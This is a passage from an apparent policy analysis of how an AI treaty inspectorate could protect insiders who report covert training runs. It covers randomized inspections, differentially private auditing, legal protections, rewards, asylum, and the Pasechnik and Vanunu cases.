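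2. The wrongdoer decides whether to break the rules. He also tells the witness how severely he will punish her if inspectors come.
3. The witness decides whether to report him.
4. The authority inspects with the probability it announced. If inspectors come, the wrongdoer carries out his threat.

The wrongdoer sees whether inspectors come but not whether the witness reported. If the authority inspects after every report and at no other time, he can tell from inspections whether she reported. He threatens her with retaliation so severe that she stays silent. No inspectors come, so he never has to carry out the threat and loses nothing by making it. The authority receives no complaints and cannot tell this site from one where everybody obeys the rules.

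One of their examples puts numbers on this. Breaking the rules is worth 5 units to the wrongdoer, and an inspection costs him 10 if he has broken them. An inspection that catches him is worth 4 units to a witness who reported him and 1 unit to a witness who didn't. Each unit of harm he does to her costs him 20 units. Let a be the chance of an inspection after a report and b the chance without one. If he threatens r units of harm, she reports only if

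a(4 − r) ≥ b(1 − r)

so to silence her he must threaten slightly more than

r = (4a − b) / (a − b)

The table applies this to four policies. A wrongdoer who obeys the rules gets 0.

| Chance of inspection after a report | Chance without a report | His payoff if he breaks the rules and she reports | His payoff if he breaks the rules and silences her | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −5 | 5 | Breaks the rules |
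| 100% | 1% | −5 | 4.1 | Breaks the rules |
| 100% | 5.4% | −5 | Just below 0 | Obeys |
| 50% | 5.2% | 0 | Just below 0 | Obeys |

A 1 percent chance of a routine inspection hardly deters the rule-breaker. At 5.4 percent he stops breaking the rules, because he would have to punish a silent witness whenever a routine inspection took place. He needs to threaten a punishment of about 4.2 units. He would lose 83 units by carrying it out and another 10 from the inspection itself. His expected loss is 5.4 percent of 93, slightly more than the 5 units he gains by breaking the rules.

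The last row is close to the policy that Chassang and Padró i Miquel consider best because it involves the fewest inspections of innocent people. In their model, an authority that sometimes ignores a report can carry out fewer routine inspections. But in this example, ignoring half of all reports reduces the rate of routine inspections only from 5.4 to 5.2 percent. An inspectorate would probably do better to act on every credible report and make a few more routine visits. Chassang and Padró i Miquel also suggest that a government might choose to act on every complaint so that nobody can suspect it of protecting the accused.

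The result depends heavily on how much the wrongdoer loses by retaliating. If he lost 1 unit for each unit of harm he inflicted, instead of 20, an authority that acted on every report would also have to inspect 32 percent of the sites nobody had reported. If he lost nothing by punishing witnesses, it would have to inspect 50 percent of them. That rate would deter him even if nobody ever reported, because a 50 percent chance of losing 10 units in an inspection equals his gain. Garbling should therefore work better against a company that needs its engineers than against a state that can detain them at little loss to itself.

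Routine inspections are still needed when there are several witnesses. Chassang and Padró i Miquel extend the model to this case and find that if the authority never inspects without a report, the wrongdoer can silence every witness by threatening them all, without ever having to retaliate. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the published version of their paper, also concludes that reports will stop if the authority responds to them too closely.

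Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer one real example, which they call merely suggestive. Until 2004, the British panel that reviews company accounts investigated only when somebody complained. It then began examining 180 to 270 companies a year on its own initiative, and complaints rose from an average of four a year to fifty. An auditor who reported a client could now blame the investigation on chance, which might explain the increase, but European accounting standards were changing at the same time.

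Garbling also lets an authority learn something from a fall in complaints. In the model, a witness facing a given wrongdoer decides whether to report by comparing the inspection rates with and without a complaint, so multiplying both rates by the same number doesn't affect her choice unless the wrongdoer changes his behaviour. Suppose an authority raises its rates from 10 and 2 percent to 50 and 10 percent, and the share of sites with a complaint falls from 12 to 7 percent. At least 5 percent of all sites must then have stopped breaking the rules. This could work for thousands of clinics or police stations, but a treaty inspectorate looking for one or two covert projects would have far too few cases.

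### From a spinner to a garbled survey

The idea of hiding behind chance goes back to a survey method that Warner, in *Randomized Response*, proposed in 1965. He wanted people to answer embarrassing questions honestly. The interviewer gives each person a spinner that points to group A with probability p and to group B otherwise. She spins it where the interviewer can't see, and says only whether it points to her own group. If s is the share of people who belong to group A, the share who say yes is

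sp + (1 − s)(1 − p)

If p is 75 percent and 40 percent of people say yes, s must be 30 percent. The interviewer learns this about the whole population, but someone who says yes has only a 56 percent chance of belonging to group A. This protection makes the survey less precise. Warner calculated that when p is 75 percent and the population is split evenly between the groups, the survey needs about 400 people to be as accurate as an ordinary survey of 100 people who all tell the truth.

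The method's weakness is that the respondent controls the chance device. In a common version, people roll a die, say yes if they roll a one or a two, and otherwise answer truthfully. But a frightened person can say no whatever she rolls. If everyone with nothing to report does this, only people with a real complaint say yes, and they can no longer plausibly attribute their answer to the die.

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested an alternative they call hard garbling. The survey system records a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the respondent says. A worker whose recorded answer is "yes" can therefore blame the system, and she doesn't have to trust her colleagues to follow instructions.

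The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers by telephone at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, with a response rate of 63 percent. They asked about threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment by the workers' direct supervisors. They randomly assigned workers to different combinations of three measures: hard garbling, friendly conversation to build trust, and leaving out questions that would identify the worker's team and supervisor. A comparison group answered direct questions without any of these measures.

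| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Estimated share reporting it across the garbled surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | 7.7% |

The researchers statistically subtracted the automatic complaints, so the increases don't include them. The increases are therefore strong evidence that deniability makes people more willing to speak. Neither the friendly conversation nor removing team details had a significant effect by itself, so workers seem to have cared more about being able to deny a complaint than about whether the record named their team.

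The garbled surveys that recorded workers' teams covered about seven workers per team on average. In teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment, there was only an 8 percent chance that a second did too. A report escrow that waited for two victims would therefore miss most cases.

The people these workers feared were supervisors in a company whose senior management had asked for the survey. An engineer on a covert project has to fear the senior management too, and perhaps her government. The survey also produced averages for a large workforce, whereas an inspectorate needs an answer about one team. Suppose it could question a team of six, and its system recorded 20 percent of all "no" answers as complaints. Even if nobody complained, the chance of at least one recorded complaint would be

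1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

so a complaint from the team would tell the inspectorate very little. With a 2 percent rate, the chance of a false complaint from the team would fall to 11 percent, which is low enough to be useful. But a recorded complaint would then also point more strongly to the person who made it. If each engineer had a 2 percent chance of really complaining, a leaked record with Clara's name on it would be genuine about half the time.

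### Two possible worlds

Richter and Kusner add the randomness later, when the authority decides whom to inspect. In their set-up, an auditor has a fixed list of targets and chooses one at each step. Reports about a target accumulate until the auditor visits it, which resets the count to zero.

To measure what the visits reveal, Richter and Kusner compare two possible worlds with the same reports, except that Clara files one in only one of them. Her managers know how the auditor makes its choices and know about all the other reports. They watch the visits and try to work out which world they are in. If the visits have almost the same probabilities in both worlds, the managers can do little better than guess.

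To define "almost the same", Richter and Kusner use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what others observe. The version they choose, called (0, δ), requires that for every set S of possible visit sequences,

P(S if she reports) ≤ P(S if she doesn't) + δ

and that the same holds with the two worlds swapped. The zero refers to a second number, ε, which in the general version allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor as well as by a fixed amount.

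Suppose δ is 0.1 and the managers conclude that somebody reported if inspectors visit twice in a year. If this rule gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, it can detect a real report at most 15 percent of the time. Richter and Kusner prove that seeing the visits can raise the managers' chance of guessing correctly by at most δ/2. Managers who initially think a report is as likely as not will therefore be right at most 55 percent of the time. The limit covers the entire sequence of visits, so it doesn't weaken as the managers watch more of them.

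The simplest way to meet this requirement is to adapt Warner's method. The auditor usually picks a target at random and otherwise picks the one with the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that with C targets, the share of random choices must be at least

1 − δC / (C − 1)

With 20 targets and δ at 0.1, this is 89.5 percent. The auditor then follows the reports only 10.5 percent of the time and will sometimes pick the right target by luck, so its chance of picking the most-reported target is at most

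10.5% + 89.5% / 20 ≈ 15%

This method picks the wrong target at least 85 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent if it ignored the reports. More reports don't help, because the method treats a lead of a hundred reports the same as a lead of one.

The guarantee is also less comforting once inspectors have arrived. Suppose nobody has reported any of the 20 targets except, possibly, Clara. The chance of a visit to her site is 15 percent if she reports and 5 percent if she doesn't. Managers who thought a report as likely as not would now put its probability at

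15 / (15 + 5) = 75%

This is consistent with the 55 percent limit, which is an average that includes the times when inspectors go somewhere else and the managers learn little. But managers are most likely to look for a source just after an inspection.

### Noisy counters

Richter and Kusner's own method makes better use of large numbers of reports. The auditor counts the reports about each target, adds random noise to every count, and visits the target with the highest noisy count. One extra report changes a count by one, which the noise easily hides. But if a target has dozens more reports than any other, the noise is unlikely to change which count is highest.

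If the noise were fresh at every step, the managers could gradually average it out. Richter and Kusner therefore build on earlier work on "continual counting", which spreads related noise over the whole series of counts. The noise then grows very slowly as the number of decisions increases. When the auditor visits a target, that target's counter restarts with new noise.

For a single decision between two targets, the chance of choosing the wrong one is

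Φ(−g / (√2 × σ))

where g is the number of reports by which one target leads, σ is the typical size of the noise, and Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a certain value. With δ at 0.1, σ is about four reports. If one target leads by six, the formula gives Φ(−1.07), or about 14 percent. If it leads by one, it gives 43 percent, which is close to tossing a coin.

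The table compares the two methods for a single decision with δ = 0.1, assuming all other targets have the same number of reports.

| Lead in reports | Two targets: randomised response | Two targets: noisy counters | Twenty targets: randomised response | Twenty targets: noisy counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 43% | 85% | 92% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 85% | 83% |
| 6 | 40% | 14% | 85% | 61% |
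| 12 | 40% | 2% | 85% | 15% |

The percentages are the chances of choosing the wrong target. With a lead of one, the noisy counters are slightly worse than randomised response. They are far better with a lead of twelve, but a team of six can produce a lead of twelve only if its members report repeatedly.

For the lead to reach even six, everyone on the team would have to report, and nobody could report any of the other sites. In the earlier example, where each of the six team members had a 10 percent chance of reporting, the chance of two or more reports was 11 percent, so the lead will usually be zero or one.

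An inspectorate would need more noise to keep the same guarantee over 100 decisions. The noise on a count that had run the whole time would be about ten reports instead of four. With two targets, the inspectorate would then make the wrong choice about 34 percent of the time when one target led by six reports, and 47 percent of the time when it led by one.

Richter and Kusner tested their method in a simulation with 50 targets and 1,000 decisions. It performed nearly as well as an auditor that always visited the target with the most reports, and much better than randomised response. However, the simulated auditor received about eleven reports per decision. That might be realistic for a labour inspectorate or a tax authority, but an inspectorate watching a few hundred data centres might receive fewer than eleven reports in a year. Richter and Kusner had no data from a real auditor, so nobody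 knows how the method would perform in practice.

The method also gives every report equal weight, so a vague complaint from someone who has never been inside the building counts as much as a detailed account of a falsified declaration. Managers could exploit this by filing invented complaints about other sites. If Clara's follow-up answers count as separate reports, her protection weakens in proportion. Four reports from her could raise the managers' chance of guessing correctly by 20 percentage points instead of five. The inspectorate should count everything she sends about one breach as a single report, but it can do so only if it knows which messages are hers.

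### What garbling could do for a team of six

Any method that satisfies the (0, δ) guarantee limits how much one report can change the chance of an inspection, so better mathematics can't solve this problem for a small team. With δ at 0.1, Clara's report can raise that chance by at most ten percentage points, and reports from all six engineers can raise it by at most sixty. A source may reasonably decide that raising the chance from 5 to 15 percent isn't worth risking prison.

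The inspectorate could choose a larger δ. In the next table, it visits 5 percent of the sites that nobody has reported. Before inspectors arrive, the managers think there is a 10 percent chance that one of their six engineers has reported the project, and they suspect all six equally.

| δ | Chance of a visit after one report | Chance that somebody reported, once inspectors arrive | Chance for each engineer |
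|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 25% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 55% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 69% | 11% |

If the inspectorate made no routine visits, its arrival would prove that somebody had reported, and each engineer would have a 17 percent chance of being the source. Garbling therefore reduces suspicion in every row, but whether this protects anyone depends on the retaliator. The state in the earlier examples that needed its engineers, and punished anyone whose probability was above 10 percent, would punish all six if there were no routine visits or in the last row, but none in the first two. The company that acted only above 25 percent wouldn't punish anyone even without garbling. The state that lost little by detaining people would detain all six in every row.

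More routine visits could protect the six engineers without making their reports less useful. If the inspectorate visited 10 percent of unreported sites and acted on every report, the chance that somebody had reported would be

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 53%

or about 9 percent for each engineer. That is as good as the middle row, and Clara could be sure that her report would lead to an inspection. In a country with 200 data centres, it would mean about twenty routine visits instead of ten.

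By Richter and Kusner's measure, this policy offers almost no privacy, because δ would be 0.9. One reason δ is so high is that their guarantee also covers what managers learn when no inspectors come. If the inspectorate acts on every report, managers who see no inspectors can conclude that nobody reported, which breaks the guarantee but doesn't put anyone in danger. For a small team, the suspicion that remains after an inspection seems a better guide than δ.

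However, the calculation depends on what the managers believed beforehand. If they already thought there was a 50 percent chance of a report, an inspection under this policy would raise it to 91 percent, or 15 percent for each engineer if suspicion is split evenly. If Ana is one of the six and seems four times as likely to report as each of the others, she bears four ninths of the suspicion, so a 53 percent chance that anybody reported means a 24 percent chance that she did. Garbling protects the group as a whole but doesn't spread suspicion more evenly within it.

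Managers must also believe that the routine visits are random. Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that the authority can commit to its announced rates. An inspectorate could do this by drawing sites in a public lottery and adding the reported sites to the list before announcing any of them. But if it published the draw's results, everyone could see which sites it had added.

### What a random choice cannot explain

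The hardest case for garbling is an undeclared cluster. Richter and Kusner's method draws at random from a fixed list, which for a treaty would presumably be a list of declared sites. It could never select an undeclared warehouse, so if inspectors turn up at one, the managers know that it wasn't chosen by chance.

Including ordinary buildings in the draw would do little to hide a report, because there are too many of them to visit often. If the inspectorate visited ten of a country's 10,000 large industrial buildings at random, each would have a 0.1 percent chance of a visit. Suppose the managers of a warehouse thought there was a 10 percent chance that somebody had reported it, and the inspectorate acts on every report. A visit would raise that chance to 99 percent.

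Real leads from other sources would give much better cover. If there were a 10 percent chance that satellite images, power records or a supplier's tip would have brought inspectors to the warehouse anyway, the probability of a report would rise only to 53 percent, as it did with routine visits to 10 percent of declared sites. An inspectorate known to be good at finding hidden clusters therefore protects its sources. But managers who know that their site is underground and draws little power from the grid could rule out most of these explanations.

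Even at a declared site, the guarantee covers only what the choice of target reveals. Richter and Kusner warn that it doesn't protect against leaked access logs, reporting channels that aren't anonymous, audits that are too narrow, or retaliation based on side information.

An auditor could inspect a single team or product instead of a whole organisation, which would make visits shorter and more precise. But if inspectors choose one secret team of six from a company of 2,000 people, the managers know which six to suspect. Inspecting the whole site would give the reporter more cover, because a report about any project there could have prompted the visit. If the site contains only the covert project, a broader visit wouldn't protect the reporter any better.

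Inspectors can also give the source away by what they do after they arrive. If they go straight to the machines that are supposedly doing customer service and ask to see customer records, the managers can infer that the source was Ana, Ben or Clara, the only people who knew the customer service work was a cover story. To avoid this, the inspectorate would have to ask similar questions at every site it visits, even those it has no reason to suspect. This would take longer, but checking declared work against customer records seems useful at any data centre.

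Side information includes everything else the managers know. Perhaps Clara took a day off before the report arrived, or looked worried when she heard inspectors were coming. Managers can still notice such things when visits are random, but they are less certain that anyone reported.

Garbling also requires a treaty that lets inspectors arrive without giving a reason. A government that receives one of the draft treaty's challenge inspections can infer that the inspectorate has evidence, and it may be entitled to ask what kind. If the inspectorate can instead use a routine visit to follow up a report, it doesn't have to disclose that it has any evidence. It would need enough routine visits to have one available when a report comes in, and permission to choose the site at short notice.

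## What can protect an insider whom anonymity cannot hide?

Routine inspections can leave managers unsure whether anyone reported, but they don't help Clara if the text of her report leaks, because only she, Ana and Ben knew that the declaration was false. An inspectorate could still hide when she contacted it, or arrange for more of her colleagues to know what she knows. Failing that, it could assume that her managers will identify her, and it could try to limit what they can do to her.

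### Visits that everyone makes

Baker and colleagues propose regular staff visits of equal length as one way to hide when a source makes contact. If visits varied in length, a source who needed forty minutes to explain a falsified declaration would stand out from colleagues who left after five.

Voluntary visits could also give Clara away. If she were the only one of the three to make one, a leaked report about the false declaration would leave the managers with one suspect. If all sixty members of the project went, the managers would have three suspects again, but the visits couldn't raise the number above three.

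The timetable of visits can also help expose an insider. Suppose staff take turns making visits over a month. Clara goes in the first week, Ana and Ben are due in the third, and inspectors arrive in the second. Managers who think the tip came from this round of visits can clear Ana and Ben. To prevent this, the inspectorate would have to wait until the round was over. That could be too late for a large cluster, since 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days.

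Having every employee visit an interviewer is practical for a medium-sized developer. If each visit lasts half an hour, one interviewer can see 16 people in an eight-hour day, so seeing 2,000 employees once takes 125 days of interviewers' time. Seeing 100,000 takes 6,250 days. Baker and colleagues suggest that large companies could send mainly their most relevant staff.

Calling people at random would save time but protect them less. If the inspectorate called one employee in ten each month, the chance that it would call neither Ana nor Ben in the same month as Clara is

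0.9² = 81%

Clara would then usually be the only one of the three who had visited that month.

The inspected party also supplies the staff list, and it could send impostors or leave out the people who work on the covert project. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the list with publication records and social media, testing whether visitors know what someone in their role should know, and checking whether the number of staff is normal for the work. Members of the group could also report that somebody is missing. These checks seem likely to catch impostors, since each would have to keep up a lie and could also reveal it. They are weaker against omissions, because leaving six names off a list of 2,000 shortens it by only 0.3 percent, and the other employees may never have heard of the six.

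Managers can also question people when they come back. Baker and colleagues want both sides to agree in advance on what inspectors may ask, partly so that a developer can learn from its employees whether inspectors pressed them for trade secrets. That safeguard is reasonable, but it gives managers an accepted reason to ask Clara what she talked about.

Inspectors could interview everyone instead of waiting for someone to volunteer information. People who have agreed on a story may contradict one another, so interviews can expose a breach even if nobody intends to reveal it. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. But both Scher and the draft treaty suggest that a researcher's home country might oversee her interview to prevent misconduct. If that country is running the covert project, its official would hear everything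 she said.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that none of this solves the problem of a loyal, compartmented team. Equal visits give people a safe opportunity to speak, but that helps only if at least one of them wants to.

### Letting more people know

The inspectorate could try to increase the number of people who know about a breach, for example by letting employees check the declarations about their own work. Baker and colleagues describe a fairly simple procedure for this. The developer loads its declarations onto a computer, and an employee reads the relevant ones while a representative of each side supervises from where neither can see the screen or keyboard. The inspectorate also takes a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. By comparing hashes, it can tell whether the developer has shown its staff an honest declaration and sent the inspectorate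 a false one.

In the invented project, this could leave nine suspects instead of three. It would also raise the chance of at least one report from 27 to 61 percent, if each person had a 10 percent chance of reporting. This measure helps both the source and the inspectorate, whereas making reports vaguer or delaying them longer protects the source but hinders the inspectorate.

But extra readers help only if they know enough to recognise the lie. An electrician who reads that a hall full of chips handles customer service can't tell whether that is true.

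Scher describes a related measure, in which five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that their organisation is neither doing nor planning prohibited research. It resembles a US law that requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts. Scher considers it cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary, who could presumably choose five people who are loyal or know nothing. The inspectorate could choose the signatories itself, but an engineer it chose might sign a false statement under pressure. She may then face punishment if the truth comes out, which gives her a new reason to keep quiet. The rules would have to let her withdraw her signature without penalty.

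Developers also have good reasons to limit what their employees know, since someone could steal a model or sell a training method to a rival. A treaty would make some of this secrecy more important, because a leaked method could help others run covert projects. Scher's list of useful measures includes keeping algorithms and data from spreading. But to check a declaration, employees only need to know roughly how large the run is and what it is for. They don't need to know how the method works, which would be much more useful to a thief.

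The larger difficulty is that a covert project can ignore rules about sharing information. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how few people may understand a very large violation. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then expanded its programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview with a British intelligence officer who later inspected some of the sites, describes a network of about fifty establishments. Tens of thousands of people worked on the civilian side alone over 25 years.

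Zilinskas (2006) reports in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* that most of the programme's scientists, engineers and technicians did not know what their work was ultimately for. Every secret activity had a "legend", a cover story that gave it a peaceful or defensive purpose. Work on a dangerous virus, for example, might be presented as vaccine development. Staff could tell a curious local official that their institute was doing secret defensive research, which was plausible because a real defensive programme existed.

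Letting these employees read their government's declarations might have achieved little. A technician who believed she was helping to develop a vaccine would have found nothing wrong with a declaration about vaccine research. The managers of a covert training run could give their staff a similar story, although the engineers who have to keep the run going would be harder to deceive.

### What the law promises a source whom managers identify

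Existing laws offer some protection to people who lose their anonymity. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers those who report anonymously and suffer retaliation after someone identifies them. If an employer dismisses such a person, it has to prove that it had other, justified reasons. The EU's AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

California's SB 53 has a similar rule for developers of the most advanced models. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains a training run might not qualify. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people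 inside the company, but doesn't mention an international inspectorate.

For a source in a tiny team, being identifiable may even help in court, because managers who had only three suspects will find it harder to argue that they did not know who reported them.

These protections depend on a government that is willing to enforce the law against an employer. When the government is the violator, it can use secrecy laws against the source, and the EU directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. A government can also criminalize a disclosure after it is made. In the early 1990s, Mirzayanov and other scientists revealed that Russia was still working on chemical weapons. Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin then signed a secret decree that retroactively made Mirzayanov's revelations a crime, according to *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, an article in the journal *Demokratizatsiya*.

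The draft treaty is meant to protect people from their own governments, which the main nuclear treaty and its inspection system do not do, according to the draft's notes. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and officials who provide credible information in good faith, as well as at-risk family members and close associates. Member states must prevent all retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution, imprisonment and travel bans. Confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports have no force. Mistreating a whistleblower breaches the treaty, and its executive council can respond by imposing extra monitoring, taking away AI hardware or calling for sanctions.

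These penalties increase what a state loses by retaliating. In an earlier example, a state gained 100 units by removing a source and lost 0.5 for each suspect it detained. Suppose the treaty's members respond to each detention with sanctions that take 200 units from the state, but only if they find out about it and agree to act.

| Chance of sanctions for each detention | Average cost of each detention | State detains anyone above | State detains a whole group if it has |
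|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.5% | fewer than 200 people |
| 10% | 20.5 | 20.5% | fewer than 5 people |
| 50% | 100.5 | nobody | no group of any size |

A 10 percent chance of sanctions would not stop the state from detaining Ana, Ben and Clara, but it would stop the state from detaining a group of nine. The sanctions therefore work better if more people know about the breach. Regular visits could also help, because the inspectorate would notice if Clara stopped coming and could insist on seeing her instead of accepting that she had resigned.

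However, the draft has serious weaknesses for insiders in the two most powerful member states, the United States and China. Its executive council would begin with only these two members, and a challenge inspection needs their consensus. A report about a covert Chinese project could therefore lead to a challenge inspection only if China agreed. The same council would decide whether a government had mistreated a whistleblower. An insider in a country without a seat on the council would have a much better chance of protection.

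Another clause requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. This conflicts with the body's duty to keep whistleblowers' identities secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary. Even if the body removed Clara's name, her government would still receive the facts that point to her, Ana and Ben. If negotiators keep both clauses, they should at least exempt whistleblowers' reports from automatic sharing.

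### Should an inspectorate pay its sources?

Money can compensate a source for a lost career. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets and gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects with their help. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

A treaty inspectorate might have no fine to share with an insider who reports a violation, because a state that breaks an AI agreement may also refuse to pay one. Member states would probably have to pay into a reward fund in advance.

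Rewards also tempt people to invent claims. Baker and colleagues propose paying only when someone can confirm the allegation independently. Suppose two of a country's 200 data centres are breaking the rules, and a successful report earns $1 million. A made-up claim about a random site has a 1 percent chance of being right, so it is worth $10,000 on average. That is enough to attract some people, though a penalty for deliberate lies would deter many of them. The rule is harder on honest sources, who take the whole risk even if managers hide the evidence before inspectors arrive. If the chance of that is 50 percent, a true report is worth half the advertised reward on average.

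Money is also a poor remedy for prison. In the whistleblowing game described earlier, reporting was worth 10 units to the source if she stayed free and cost her 40 if she went to jail. With three suspects, one of whom the state jails at random, and no protection from a regulator, her average payoff is

10 − 50/3 ≈ −6.7

A reward worth 7 units would be just enough to make reporting worthwhile if the insider received it whatever happened. If the state jails all three suspects, the reward would have to be worth more than 40 units, and she could make little use of it in jail.

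### Leaving before the report

An insider can instead leave the country first and report from abroad. With the same payoffs, she ends up 4 units better off if exile subtracts 6 units and she is safe once she has left. The draft treaty would require member states to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, provide safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their transit.

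Protection must extend to the insider's family. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for British intelligence, defected in 1985 when his superiors became suspicious. His wife and two daughters were still in Moscow six years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Soviet Spy Hopes for Reunion*. His wife said she had divorced him because the KGB promised to leave her alone if she did. Gordievsky was a spy, not a whistleblower, but a government could put the same pressure on an engineer's family. Ken Alibek, a senior figure in Biopreparat, recounts in *Biohazard* that he took his family with him when he fled to the United States in 1992.

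Asylum law may not automatically cover a treaty whistleblower. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted", and according to the draft's notes, it may need an amendment or supplementary agreement to include people who report AI violations. Asylum also can't wait for proof the way a reward can. An inspectorate could pay Clara a year later, but she would need somewhere to live on the day she left.

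### Vladimir Pasechnik

The Biopreparat case shows what one well-placed insider can achieve this way. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's leading institutes, was visiting France in late October 1989 when he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. According to Zilinskas, British intelligence checked his identity within a few hours and flew him to England, where he spent several years in a safe house answering questions.

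Davis, who helped to debrief Pasechnik, says Britain already had the "bones" of the story but few details about weapons. Pasechnik described a vast secret network that was developing plague and other diseases, including genetically engineered strains, for use in a major war.

The Soviet government had plenty of time to prepare, because the head of an institute can't disappear unnoticed. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal documents to show how officials prepared for questions and decided to continue the concealment. The British and American ambassadors protested in Moscow in May 1990. That summer, Soviet officials drafted a reply that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons" for Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze to give his American counterpart.

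British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, more than 14 months after Pasechnik left. Their hosts had removed whatever they could. At one site, Davis asked for a light inside a steel test chamber, and the hosts claimed the bulb or switch was broken. When a colleague handed him a torch, one of the hosts grabbed his arm and wouldn't let go. The chamber's steel door was badly dented, as if by explosions, but the hosts said workmen had used a hammer on it because it hadn't fitted properly.

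The visit made the visitors more suspicious, but the concealment continued even after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two governments therefore learned from Pasechnik's evidence long before it changed Soviet behavior. A 14-month delay would be disastrous for an inspectorate trying to stop a training run that might last a few weeks.

Britain did protect Pasechnik himself. The press didn't name him until January 1993, when The Spectator (1993) said it was the first British publication to do so. His anonymity kept him out of the public eye but could hardly have hidden him from his former employers, who knew who was missing. He was safe because the government of the country he was in wanted to protect him.

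### Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu also left before he spoke, but he had much less protection. He was a technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant near Dimona from 1976 to 1985. In 1986 he gave his evidence to the Sunday Times in London, and experts concluded from it that Israel had up to 200 nuclear warheads, according to Democracy Now!'s *Mordechai Vanunu Still in Jail*. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he was not reporting a broken agreement to an inspectorate. But Israel's response shows what a determined state may do to a source abroad.

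Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, an account from the newspaper's side, says that agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, were already following Vanunu in London. They had orders to do nothing there that might damage relations between Britain and Israel. The newspaper questioned him for nearly three weeks and postponed the story to check it further. He became restless and began to go out alone. In Leicester Square he met a woman who called herself Cindy and said she was an American tourist. She suggested a holiday in Italy.

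On 30 September 1986 they flew to Rome, where Israeli agents drugged and kidnapped him. The newspaper published his story days later. An Israeli court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent 11 of them in solitary confinement, according to Amnesty International (2015), and more than a decade after his release in 2004 the authorities still barred him from leaving the country or approaching foreign embassies.

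The careful checking of Vanunu's story gave the agents time to reach him. An inspectorate would also need to test an insider's story before acting on it, and should have her somewhere safe before it starts. Vanunu had journalists to look after him, whereas Pasechnik had an intelligence service and a safe house. Diplomacy also seems to have protected Vanunu, but only while he was in London.

### Whistleblower or recruited agent?

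A government is likely to view a source differently if a foreign power has paid or sheltered them. The notes to the draft treaty acknowledge that rewards may look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Some of the treaty's precedents for asylum support that suspicion. One, a 1949 US law, let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year, with their immediate families, if this served national security or intelligence work. Pasechnik's hosts were also intelligence officers.

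A source can face this anger even if no state recruited them. J. Weekly reported that Shimon Peres, Israel's prime minister when Vanunu spoke out, complained years later about a man who gets up one morning and "decides what is good for the country".

Supporters of the treaty can reply that its members would have agreed to these reports in advance. Baker and colleagues think states may accept a formal whistleblower programme as legitimate, unlike espionage. Scher suggests that world leaders could also publicly encourage whistleblowing and declare that taking part in prohibited research is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A government that had given such an order would find it more awkward to call someone a traitor for obeying it.

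The distinction would be clearer if the rewards came from a common fund and asylum came from a neutral country. But the draft treaty would still send every report to both the United States and China for verification that builds on their intelligence services. A Chinese prosecutor could truthfully say that an engineer's information had reached American intelligence, and an American prosecutor could say the same about China. The exemption for whistleblowers' reports would therefore help protect sources from accusations of spying as well as from identification.

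Leaving first also has disadvantages for the inspectorate, because Clara could no longer tell it what was happening inside the project, and her managers would start hiding evidence as soon as they noticed she was missing. If she left during a two-week holiday, the inspectorate would have at most 14 days before her managers expected her back. Under the draft treaty, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, so an inspection within those 14 days is possible if the council acts quickly.

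Her departure might at least spare Ana, whom the managers would otherwise suspect first. But a state could still punish Ana and Ben for failing to stop her, or as a warning to others. The draft treaty's ban on retaliation also covers close associates who are at risk, but its offer of asylum mentions only whistleblowers and their families.
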